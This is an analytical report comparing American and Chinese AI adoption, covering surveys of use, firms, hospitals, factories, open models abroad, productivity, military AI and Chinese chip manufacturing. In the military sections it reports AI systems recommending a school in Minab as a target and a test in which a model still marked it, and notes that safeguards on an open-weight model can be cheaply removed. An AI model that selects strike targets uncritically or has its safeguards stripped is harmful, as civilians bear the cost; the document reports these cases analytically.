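|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese official count | Whole population | Any reported use | December 2025 | | 42.8% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Ages 18 to 64 | Any reported use | August 2025 | About 55% | |
| Microsoft | Ages 15 to 64 | Activity on devices | Published November 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Microsoft | Ages 15 to 64 | Activity on devices | April to June 2026 | 33.0% | |

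In the United States, the survey found about twice as many users as Microsoft did, as expected if many people use AI only occasionally. In China, the official count is four times Microsoft's. Chinese people might be more likely to say they use AI, or the official survey might count more trivial uses, but Microsoft is probably also missing a lot of Chinese users, because many of them use AI through phone apps, which Windows devices do not record.

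Some direct evidence suggests that Microsoft's estimate for China is too low. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, which is two and a half times the number of Chinese users that Microsoft's estimate implies for all chatbots together. The ByteDance figure is about a year newer and includes people who use the app for a few minutes a month, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Microsoft says its coverage is limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft plans to include more services in its next report and expects this to raise China's rate in particular.

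In the United States, Microsoft's method finds half as many users as a survey does. If the same were true in China, it would find roughly 300 million users there, or 31% of the working-age population, close to the American rate of 28.3% at the end of 2025. This estimate depends on the Chinese survey being as reliable as the American one, which is uncertain, and it includes children and pensioners among the working-age users. But it means that the American lead in personal use could be anything from nearly two to one down to nothing.

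National averages also hide differences between cities and rural areas. In the United States, AI use averages 32.9% in metropolitan counties and is much lower in rural ones, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. China has a larger rural population, so its big cities may well use AI as much as American ones even if the country as a whole does not.

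### Firms

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In September 2025 about 10% said yes. Later that year the bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%, almost entirely because of the new wording. Most American firms are small, and the survey counts a corner shop as much as Walmart, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is much higher.

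Consultancies report higher numbers because they mostly survey managers and professionals. In a McKinsey survey from March 2025, cited by CSIS, 56% of respondents in Greater China and 57% in North America used AI for work. In Greater China, 25% used it only for work and 31% for both work and private purposes, compared with 15% and 42% in North America, so respondents in Greater China were less likely to also use it privately. The survey suggests that managers and professionals in the two regions are about equally likely to use AI at work, but it gives little idea of how much small businesses such as factories and dentists' offices use it.

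The most striking Chinese claim is that the share of industrial firms using large models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Some of the increase could be real, because DeepSeek released cheap and free models in January 2025 and local officials encouraged firms to try them. But a rise of 38 points in a year is far larger than any in the American figures, and a change in which firms answered the survey could produce it even if no firm changed its behaviour.

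Suppose that 60% of large industrial firms use AI and 5% of small ones do, and that neither share changes. If large firms make up 10% of the sample one year and 80% the next, the measured rate goes from 10.5% to 49%. A broader definition of use could also raise the rate, for instance by counting a firm where one engineer uses DeepSeek to summarise manuals. Unless the sample and the exact question are known for both years, the 47.5% is better evidence that many firms have tried AI than that half of Chinese industry depends on it, and it should not be compared with the Census Bureau's 18%.

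Revenue avoids some of these problems, because firms seldom keep paying for a tool that nobody uses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earn more than $86 billion a quarter from cloud computing, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei earn less than $8 billion, according to The Wire China (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. These ratios exaggerate the difference in use, since American companies sell far more abroad and charge more for the same work. If Chinese prices were a third of American ones, a tenth of the revenue would mean about 30% as much use. That would still be a large American lead, especially per person, since China has more than four times as many people.

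### Cloud services, business software and hospital records

In November 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published the fullest argument that the United States leads in applying AI, and Minval carried it at length in Russian. Besides the number of users, the article covers what firms need before AI can do much for them.

Firms whose customer records, orders and accounts are already in online business software can often get AI by switching on a new feature, while firms that keep them on paper or in separate spreadsheets have to digitise them first. American firms use cloud services more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. In a 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries, the United States ranked 17th and China was in the lower half. Small firms benefit most from ready-made software because they rarely have engineers who could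 adapt an open model.

After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, reports spread that Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments were rapidly adopting its model. Within months, analysts found that adoption was mostly slow and shallow. Many institutions had bought standalone machines with the model already installed. Staff could ask these machines general questions, but the machines weren't connected to the institutions' own software.

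Small hospitals had a more basic problem, because they had no information systems to collect the data the model needed. Many hospitals, especially rural ones, still keep patient records on paper, and electronic records are often incomplete or follow different standards. Without records, a model can explain what a drug does but cannot detect that a patient's kidney function has been declining for a year. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records, and hospitals have built AI into them to suggest treatments, predict risks and prepare bills.

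The comparison is a little unfair because it compares American doctors in general with small and rural Chinese hospitals. A large hospital in Shanghai may have excellent records. But China's weaker hospitals treat many people, and the mechanism is convincing because it explains how a hospital can have a very good model and get little from it.

The rest of the argument is about institutions. From 2015 to 2019 American researchers published more than twice as many joint university-company AI papers as Chinese researchers did. Chinese universities hesitate to work with companies partly because they fear losing the rights to their inventions, whereas American law has encouraged universities to commercialise research since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. China awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, compared with 34,000 in the United States, but only 38 Chinese universities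 had a researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2023 and 2024, compared with 150 American universities. Central plans may also misdirect effort. For example, officials who follow AI Plus literally might move money from health care, where AI clearly helps, to the plan's vaguer goal of global cooperation.

Much of this repeats Jeffrey Ding's argument with newer numbers, so it should not count as independent support for his theory. The university count has moved slightly in China's favour since 2020 and 2021, when Ding found 29 universities in China and 159 in the United States.

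The larger weakness is that these measures mostly cover readiness for AI, and some are several years old. They make an American lead likely but don't show its size. China could also skip a stage, as it did when its shoppers went from cash to phone payments. An AI agent that can read photographs of paper records would make the lack of business software less of a handicap, though people would still have to photograph the records.

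### Factories, platforms and the case for China

People who think China is ahead are usually thinking of uses other than office software. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in manufacturing, ports, power grids, hospitals and consumer products. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Hao Chen argued that better language models do not automatically bring a lead in deploying AI in the physical world. This is a good answer to the *Foreign Affairs* argument, at least for factories, because a camera that checks phone cases for scratches, for example, produces its own data and doesn't need the firm's accounts to be in the cloud.

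China's position is strongest in robots. According to CSIS, it had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, about five times as many as the United States, which had 393,700. China also has far more manufacturing workers, roughly 100 million compared with 13 million, so it has about 20 robots per thousand workers while the United States has about 30. The International Federation of Robotics has ranked China well above the United States in robots per worker, but its figures imply a Chinese manufacturing workforce of under 40 million.

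Most of these machines also use little or no AI. A typical welding robot repeats a movement that an engineer programmed. The robots matter for AI mainly because Chinese firms have suppliers, technicians and production lines that they can add AI to, and because working machines can produce training data. Embodied AI, such as humanoid robots that decide how to pick something up, is still at an early stage in both countries. RAND found that Chinese developers are six times as likely as American ones to work on humanoids, which shows where Chinese companies are putting their effort. Showing that China is ahead in using them would require figures on robots doing paid work.

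Chinese apps may also spread AI faster than American business software. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became a craze in China in early 2026. Chinese platforms let people connect it with a click, while Americans had to set it up themselves on WhatsApp or Instagram. Chinese users used it to translate livestreams and answer complaints about takeaway food, and some people made a living installing it for others. City governments offered free computing and cash rewards, and the shopping site Tmall reported that computer sales rose 40% in March as people bought machines to run it.

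*Foreign Affairs* draws the opposite conclusion from OpenClaw, because the enthusiasm soon faded when security flaws and disappointing results put people off. Both accounts may be right. Chinese people seem very willing to try AI, and Chinese platforms can offer it to them within days. But computer sales in March are poor evidence of how people used those computers in October, and productivity depends on that later use.

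Qian attributes many claims of a Chinese lead to taking "examples as the whole landscape". That seems a fair criticism of the Stimson Center's list of industries, which includes no rates of use. The evidence suggests that the United States leads in AI for office work and health care, while China has the better base for AI in factories and may already use more of it there. The conclusion about factories is less certain because nobody has measured industrial AI in both countries by the same method.

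### Chinese models abroad

Chinese open-weight models have spread more widely than American ones. Developers on Hugging Face have made more than 150,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Munga, and 83,000 from Google's models, which come second. Qwen has had over 700 million downloads, and in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Graylin.

These numbers are better evidence of popularity among developers than of use by the public. One company's servers may download a model again every time they start, and many of the 150,000 adapted models probably have no users except their makers. OpenRouter attracts programmers who like to switch between models, while large customers of Anthropic or OpenAI tend to buy directly. OpenRouter also measures use by the amount of text models process, which favours cheap models that people can run for hours.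 The United States has a large lead in ordinary chatbots. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users.

The services people choose also depend on which ones they can get. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's chatbot has done well in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services are often unavailable, and in much of Africa, where its low price helps. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) found in March that Chinese censorship had not put foreign users off, contrary to what some observers expected. This is plausible, because a developer who wants a model to translate crop advice will seldom need it to discuss censored subjects.

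Munga's study of Africa for the Carnegie Endowment shows how weak a developer's attachment to a Chinese model can be. In Uganda, Sunflower, a language model that handles several local languages, is built on the Chinese model Qwen 3. Its developer switched to Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less compute to run, fit on phones, and can learn from speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read well. Munga concludes that developers choose Chinese models for what they offer rather than out of loyalty to China, and that competitive American products could win them back.

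If so, a country gets less power from spreading open-weight models than the download figures suggest. Alibaba earns nothing when a Ugandan developer runs Qwen on a rented server, unless Alibaba owns the server. Beijing also cannot cut that developer off, a point emphasised in a *Foreign Policy* essay that Minval Politika summarised in October. This attracts governments that worry about losing access to American models, but it also means that nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. China's gains are more indirect, such as foreign programmers' familiarity with its tools and perhaps later sales of cloud services and chips.

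### Whether the use shows in productivity

Wide use would matter most for national power if it raised output per worker, and none of the figures above measures that. Microsoft warns that a high share of users does not show that AI has made firms more productive, improved their decisions or added to growth, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking at 73.3%, but few people would call it the world's strongest AI economy on that basis.

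Simple arithmetic shows why any effect is hard to see so far. A person who only just meets Microsoft's threshold uses AI for 90 minutes a month, or about 0.9% of a 160-hour working month. The first calculation in the table assumes that AI saves this person as much time as they spend using it. Other people use AI much more, so the table also shows the result if the average user saves 5% of working time, about what American users reported to Bick and colleagues in late 2024. Both calculations assume that workers use AI at the same rate as the population covered by each estimate.

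| Estimate of use | Share using AI | Time saved in the whole economy, if users save 0.9% | If users save 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Microsoft, mid-2026 | 33.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| China, Microsoft, published November 2025 | 15.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| China, official count, December 2025 | 42.8% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

Even the largest of these savings would arrive over several years. A gain of half a percentage point a year would be valuable in either country, but economists would struggle to detect it in the national statistics. American productivity growth can differ by more than a percentage point from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI, and output per worker in China has been growing by around 5% a year anyway. The comparison in the table also depends on measurement, since China gains less than the United States on Microsoft's estimate and more on the official one.

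Saved time may not become output, either. An employee who writes reports faster might write longer reports or go home earlier. Microsoft's Work Trend Index surveyed 20,000 workers in ten countries who use AI. It found that company culture, support from managers and staff development were more than twice as strongly linked to AI's perceived effect as the workers' own attitudes and habits. The survey measures workers' beliefs about AI's effect, not their output, and Microsoft sells AI to their employers. Still, the result fits the history of electricity in factories.

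So far, the good evidence of gains comes from particular firms and tasks, such as AI inspection at the Guangdong factory. China's claim about its industrial firms could provide a clearer test. If nearly half of them really have made AI part of how they work within a year or two, output per worker in Chinese industry should soon rise noticeably faster than before, and faster than in similar industries elsewhere. Otherwise, most of those firms were probably only trying AI out.

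## Military use

Armed forces may be an exception to the theory that wide use matters most. Ding, whose theory is about economic growth, told the Senate committee that analysts may be right to put innovation first when they study military power. A firm with a slightly worse model than its competitor still gets most of the benefit, but a navy that finds enemy ships slightly too late may lose its own ships.

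Ding added that a military can be first to field an advanced system but slow to spread it through its branches. One squadron might fly with AI-controlled drones for years before the others have trained with them.

### What the two armed forces plan

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernisation in three steps. It acquired modern machines, then began to connect them through networks and collect data, and now wants AI to analyse the data and speed up decisions. Chinese leaders call the last step intelligentisation. The PLA is still working on the last two steps at once, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

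The Pentagon thinks China's main theory of how to fight is probably "system destruction warfare", in which the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. AI would help find the weak points and direct strikes at them. The PLA also hopes that software which recommends decisions will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

Much of the military use of AI depends more on good sensors, networks and data than on having the world's best model. But Chinese strategists expect the advantage in a future war to go to the force that is better at both developing and adopting AI, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

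The American strategy is a memorandum issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying models. China's published doctrine, as CSET describes it, has no equivalent.

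But only one of the memo's seven headings on how the department should work is about having the newest models. Most of the others are about putting AI to use faster by removing bureaucratic obstacles, letting small teams compete and redesigning tactics around AI. Hegseth calls adoption rates and the speed of each development cycle "decisive variables". He also accepts more risk, writing that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using models that do not reliably do what people intend. He lists American model innovation, computing power and two decades of combat data among the advantages the military already has and should exploit.

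The memo sets up seven projects, including work on drone swarms and on AI agents that help commanders manage battles. Another is GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial language models. Hegseth had announced the site in December, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

The memo sets deadlines and measures of use, so it is closer to AI Plus than to the civilian AI Action Plan. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. The usage figures have the same weakness as Beijing's penetration targets, because a unit can use a system more without fighting any better. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and has not commented on the projects' status, according to War on the Rocks.

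### What Chinese tenders show

What the PLA tries to buy is a better guide to Chinese priorities than its doctrine. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Units asked for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away, to detect ships and submarines, to predict unrest from news and social media, and to make deepfakes. Most of the projects had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon, so the PLA seems to be running many cheap experiments at once.

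CSET also studied 2,857 contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, but 11 of the 15 most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the military.

DeepSeek changed this pattern somewhat. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents, from six months of 2025, for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters reporters saw a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The state arms maker Norinco has shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can do combat-support work autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour.

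A tender shows what a unit wanted, not whether anyone built it or it worked. Reuters could not establish that companies had made all the products. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that two US House committees cited a notice for a cyber training range in which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack", but the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used the model. Dozens of documents are also a very small share of the notices on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day.

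The published performance figures are no more reliable. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, so the assessments can't have been very deep.

The CSET researchers also wrote about the tenders in *Foreign Affairs*, where, as quoted in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, they said the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on gradual gains. That fits the evidence, but public tenders would give this impression even if it were wrong, because the PLA uses them largely to reach commercial suppliers and a secret programme to build a frontier model would not appear among them.

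### Which military uses need the best models

The case for needing a frontier model is strongest in cyber operations. Defenders can repair the flaws that ordinary tools find, so an attacker gains most from a model that finds flaws nobody else has found. This advantage may not last long, though. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

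Weaker models can also do damage when the target is poorly defended. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial firms, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. CNAS (2026) therefore recommends judging Chinese models by what they can do, and not only by how far they trail American ones. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, says China has models it has not released, so the gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

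Intelligence analysis needs good models too, though not always the best. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, pick out key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Many models can translate a report, but connecting details across thousands of reports takes a stronger model and long sessions on advanced chips, the kind of use that American chip rules make hardest for China. The Modern War Institute at West Point similarly argues that AI in military operations needs continuous, large-scale inference.

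Secrecy further limits the choice of model. An army can hardly send classified documents to a foreign company's servers, so it may be unable to use the best model in the world. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit got round this by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then training a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* reports the example, which comes from a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. GPT-3.5 was far behind the frontier when the researchers' paper appeared in 2025, but it was good enough for this purpose.

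Drones mostly need small models. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its base, so the model that recognises targets has to run on the drone itself, on a chip that draws little power. The same Reuters review describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could analyse live video on a drone without a connection. Experts at a PLA artillery academy have written that DeepSeek's R1 is far too large for small autonomous craft. They also warned that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

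Cheap drones can be deadly with little or no AI. On 1 March 2026, an undetected Iranian one-way drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are spreading too widely to give the United States the kind of advantage it once had from stealth aircraft and precision weapons. In logistics, too, an army can predict which trucks will need new parts with far simpler models than a chatbot uses.

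Most of these uses would need few chips by the standards of a commercial laboratory. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to run two mid-sized models. Sixteen H100s do not have enough memory to hold the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, says the country already has more than enough domestic chips for all its military uses. McFaul and Bresnick point to hundreds of tenders that ask for advanced American-designed hardware, but they cannot tell how much of it the PLA obtained.

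Supporters of chip controls have a better argument, which is that the PLA adapts models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so slowing those companies would eventually slow the PLA. The delay would matter most in cyber operations and much less for drones, which can use models that are already public.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The best-known case of wide military use is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video. The software company Palantir now runs its successor, the Maven Smart System, which by some accounts combines intelligence from more than 150 sources and helps staff choose targets. Almost all the US military's main commands use it, according to *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times that cites CSIS and the Pentagon.

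Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. If Graylin's sources are right, the planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude, which was far behind the frontier. The speed of the strikes probably came more from software that already connected intelligence, planners and weapons than from the model, so Maven is good evidence that application matters in war.

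It is also evidence of what can go wrong. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 123 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

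How much AI contributed to the strike is still unclear, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg, which is that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI were to blame. Its headline goes well beyond what they said. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

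David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. That is likely, but a person approving targets at great speed may accept whatever the system recommends. Claude's part is even less clear. In June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. In November, Iran told the UN Security Council that American forces had used both Maven and Claude to choose targets.

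Newer satellite photographs might have prevented the attack, since those from 2024 and 2025 show a wall between the school and a neighbouring military compound. But when the testing company Vals gave such photographs to AI models in a simplified exercise, Claude Opus 5.5 still marked the school as a target in 69% of trials. The exercise suggests that better data alone would not make these models safe for choosing targets, though it does not show that any model contributed to the real strike.

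High speed makes even a low error rate dangerous. If a system recommends 1,000 targets and 99% are correct, its users have one day to find the ten wrong ones. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes could catch some errors, but a second system that relies on the same outdated images would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

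### Turning a breakthrough into something usable

Jim Mitre, who wrote with Kahl about the several AI races, tries to combine the two views in the December issue of Foreign Affairs. He expects AI to keep producing discoveries that matter for security, especially where a machine can check the answer. Most of these discoveries are now in cybersecurity, and others may follow in biology, codebreaking, electronic warfare and materials. Mitre expects private companies and academics to make most of the discoveries with commercial models, so Washington cannot keep the discoveries from rivals for long.

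Mitre therefore wants the government to build a "conversion machine", an organised ability to anticipate breakthroughs, judge which ones matter, and develop and deploy something based on them before rivals do. In one of Mitre's examples, two security companies used AI to find flaws in PHP, software behind an estimated 70% of the world's websites. To benefit, an agency would have to hear about the flaws, find out which government sites had them and repair those sites before foreign hackers attacked. A better model may be needed to find the flaws, but it is little help if the repairs wait months for approval.

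The earlier formula for a head start (the lead, plus the rival's time to field a model, minus one's own) shows how much this matters. Both rows assume a five-month lead, as with Mythos and Zhipu, and a PLA fielding time of three to six months, the usual length of its small projects. For the American fielding time, the first row uses Hegseth's 30-day target and the second uses the twelve months that Graylin says approval can take.

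| American time to field a model | Result with a five-month lead | Result with no lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 to 10 months ahead | 2 to 5 months ahead |
| 12 months | 1 to 4 months behind | 6 to 9 months behind |

Cutting the American delay from twelve months to one gains eleven months, more than twice the whole lead. The column with no lead is relevant because many of the discoveries Mitre has in mind will reach Washington and Beijing at the same time, for example when a university publishes them. A country's lead in models then gives its armed forces no head start, unless the government hears of the discovery before it becomes public.

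The figures probably make both militaries look further along than they are. A three-month trial in one PLA unit does not mean the whole force uses the system, and troops who receive a new model within 30 days still have to learn to fight with it. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, from the US Army War College, argues that American procurement cannot match the pace at which China adapts civilian technology and Russia learns on the battlefield. If so, Hegseth's target is far from normal practice.

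Mitre's plan also includes judging what a new capability can do and where it fails, which a 30-day deadline leaves little time for. For a system that picks targets, this means testing it on cases like Minab. An armed force could save weeks by skipping the tests, but it could then discover the failures in a war.

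## How far China's own chips can close the gap

American export rules would matter much less to China if its own factories could make enough good AI chips. They already make a lot, and Chinese designers now sell more AI chips in China than Nvidia does. DeepSeek serves one of its lighter models to the public on Huawei's Ascend chips. But each Ascend chip is weak by Nvidia's standards, and Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory.

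### Why unit counts mislead

The market research firm IDC counted shipments of 2.008 million AI accelerators (chips that train and run AI models) in China in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's chip unit 4% and Hygon 3%.

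Huawei trails Nvidia by more in total computing performance than in the number of chips it makes. In a September 2026 report on whether Huawei can catch Nvidia by 2030, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year with the combined performance of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 0.59 H100s each. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100s. At 0.59 H100s each, Huawei's half-year sales of 572,000 chips equal roughly 336,000 H100s, or five or six days of Nvidia's worldwide production. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 435,000 H100s, depending on the mix of newer but slower Ascend 950s and older 910Cs.

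Nvidia's number is even harder to interpret, because IDC did not say which products it counted or whether it included smuggled chips. If all 678,000 were H20s, they would equal about 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Huawei's total. If all were Blackwell chips, they would equal about 1.6 million, nearly five times Huawei's total. IDC's shares therefore show that Chinese buyers are switching to Chinese chips, but not who supplies most of the country's new compute.

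### Chip design

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 when both work with 4-bit numbers, and Epoch expects that next year Nvidia's best chip will be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's.

The 950 is also slower than the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations saw this as a possible sign of trouble in Chinese factories. Epoch's explanation is similar. The 910C joined two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, and Huawei got many of those dies from TSMC through a shell company. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, so Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres to make them easier to manufacture.

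Huawei's designers have made clever use of what they can get by splitting the 950 into two versions, one for each stage of answering a request. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for reading the prompt, which depends mostly on arithmetic. The 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has memory two and a half times as fast and is meant for writing the answer.

The 950DT compares even better once price is included. Epoch guesses that it will cost about $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, a dollar would buy 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia but the same memory bandwidth from either company. The 950DT could be a reasonable purchase for work that depends mainly on memory, such as long agent sessions, if the price guess is right and Huawei can make enough chips.

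### Lithography

A lithography machine prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength. The best deep ultraviolet machines, called immersion machines, shine the light through a film of water to sharpen the image, and can print circuits of the 28-nanometre generation in one exposure. SMIC reaches the much denser 7-nanometre generation by exposing the same layer several times, and each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the one before.

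SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SemiAnalysis took apart a chip from the N+3 line and found that SMIC had matched the density of N6, an older TSMC process, but that doing so had added complexity and reduced both efficiency and control over the process.

SMIC still does this work on machines from the Dutch company ASML. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. Potkin (2026) of Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. According to Tom's Hardware, the state set it up in 2023, and it absorbed engineers from a start-up with ties to Huawei and from SMEE, a state-owned maker of lithography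 machines. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, compares this with the 131 immersion systems that ASML shipped in 2025. At that rate, ASML would ship as many machines in about ten weeks as Aishengna planned to make in the two years combined.

By the end of July Aishengna had delivered its first five lithography machines, and chipmakers had begun testing them on 28-nanometre production lines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Besides printing a sharp pattern, a machine used in a factory must work fast, cause few defects, align successive layers precisely and run for long periods without stopping, according to All About Industries. Nobody has published evidence of how Aishengna's machines perform on these four measures. Making 7-nanometre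 chips would require far more precise alignment than making 28-nanometre ones, according to Tom's Hardware.

Even if a machine passes these tests, China would still depend on foreign suppliers for some time. Killian says key parts come from Japan. Chinese companies also hold less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

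Past announcements are a mixed guide to later results. SMEE announced a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023, but no factory has used it, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. SMEE's simpler dry machines, which print older kinds of chips, have done much better. By the company's account in Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, they have processed more than 10 million wafers and are in working order over 92% of the time.

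In June the AI Futures Project forecast that China would not produce immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews treated the July reports as an embarrassment for that forecast in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The reports are some evidence against the forecast, but five machines on trial are far short of commercial scale. James reports a forecast that China will not have a viable machine for 7-nanometre chips until 2038. China's extreme ultraviolet machines were still prototypes in July, according to Stratfor's *China* (2026).

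The domestic machine may prove most useful as a backup in case Western governments stop sales of foreign machines to China or the servicing of those already there. ASML can still sell China some of its older deep ultraviolet machines, and it expects the country to provide about 20% of its sales this year.

### Factory yield

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Defects land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely than a small one to catch at least one. A standard approximation is:

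yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch assumes that 70% of the dies for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip work, and calculates that at the same defect density only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The formula also gives the share of working dies for the two Ascend chips.

| Die | Area | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
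| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950 (two dies per chip) | About 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (two dies per chip) | About 665 mm² | 18% |
| A die near the largest possible size | 800 mm² | 12% |

Not counting waste at the wafer's edge, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would provide working dies for about 31 of the 950s but only nine of the 910Cs, which is a good reason to accept a slower chip.

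These figures depend on the assumed 70%, and the only direct estimate is a little worse. Heffernan cites CNAS, which put SMIC's 7-nanometre yield at 26% in September, compared with 90% at TSMC. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* argued that low yields would make N+3 unworkable for data-centre chips, though N+3 worked for phones. Huawei has gone ahead with the 950 on N+3 anyway. TechInsights may be right that doing so makes little commercial sense, but Huawei's customers have few alternatives and Beijing wants the chips.

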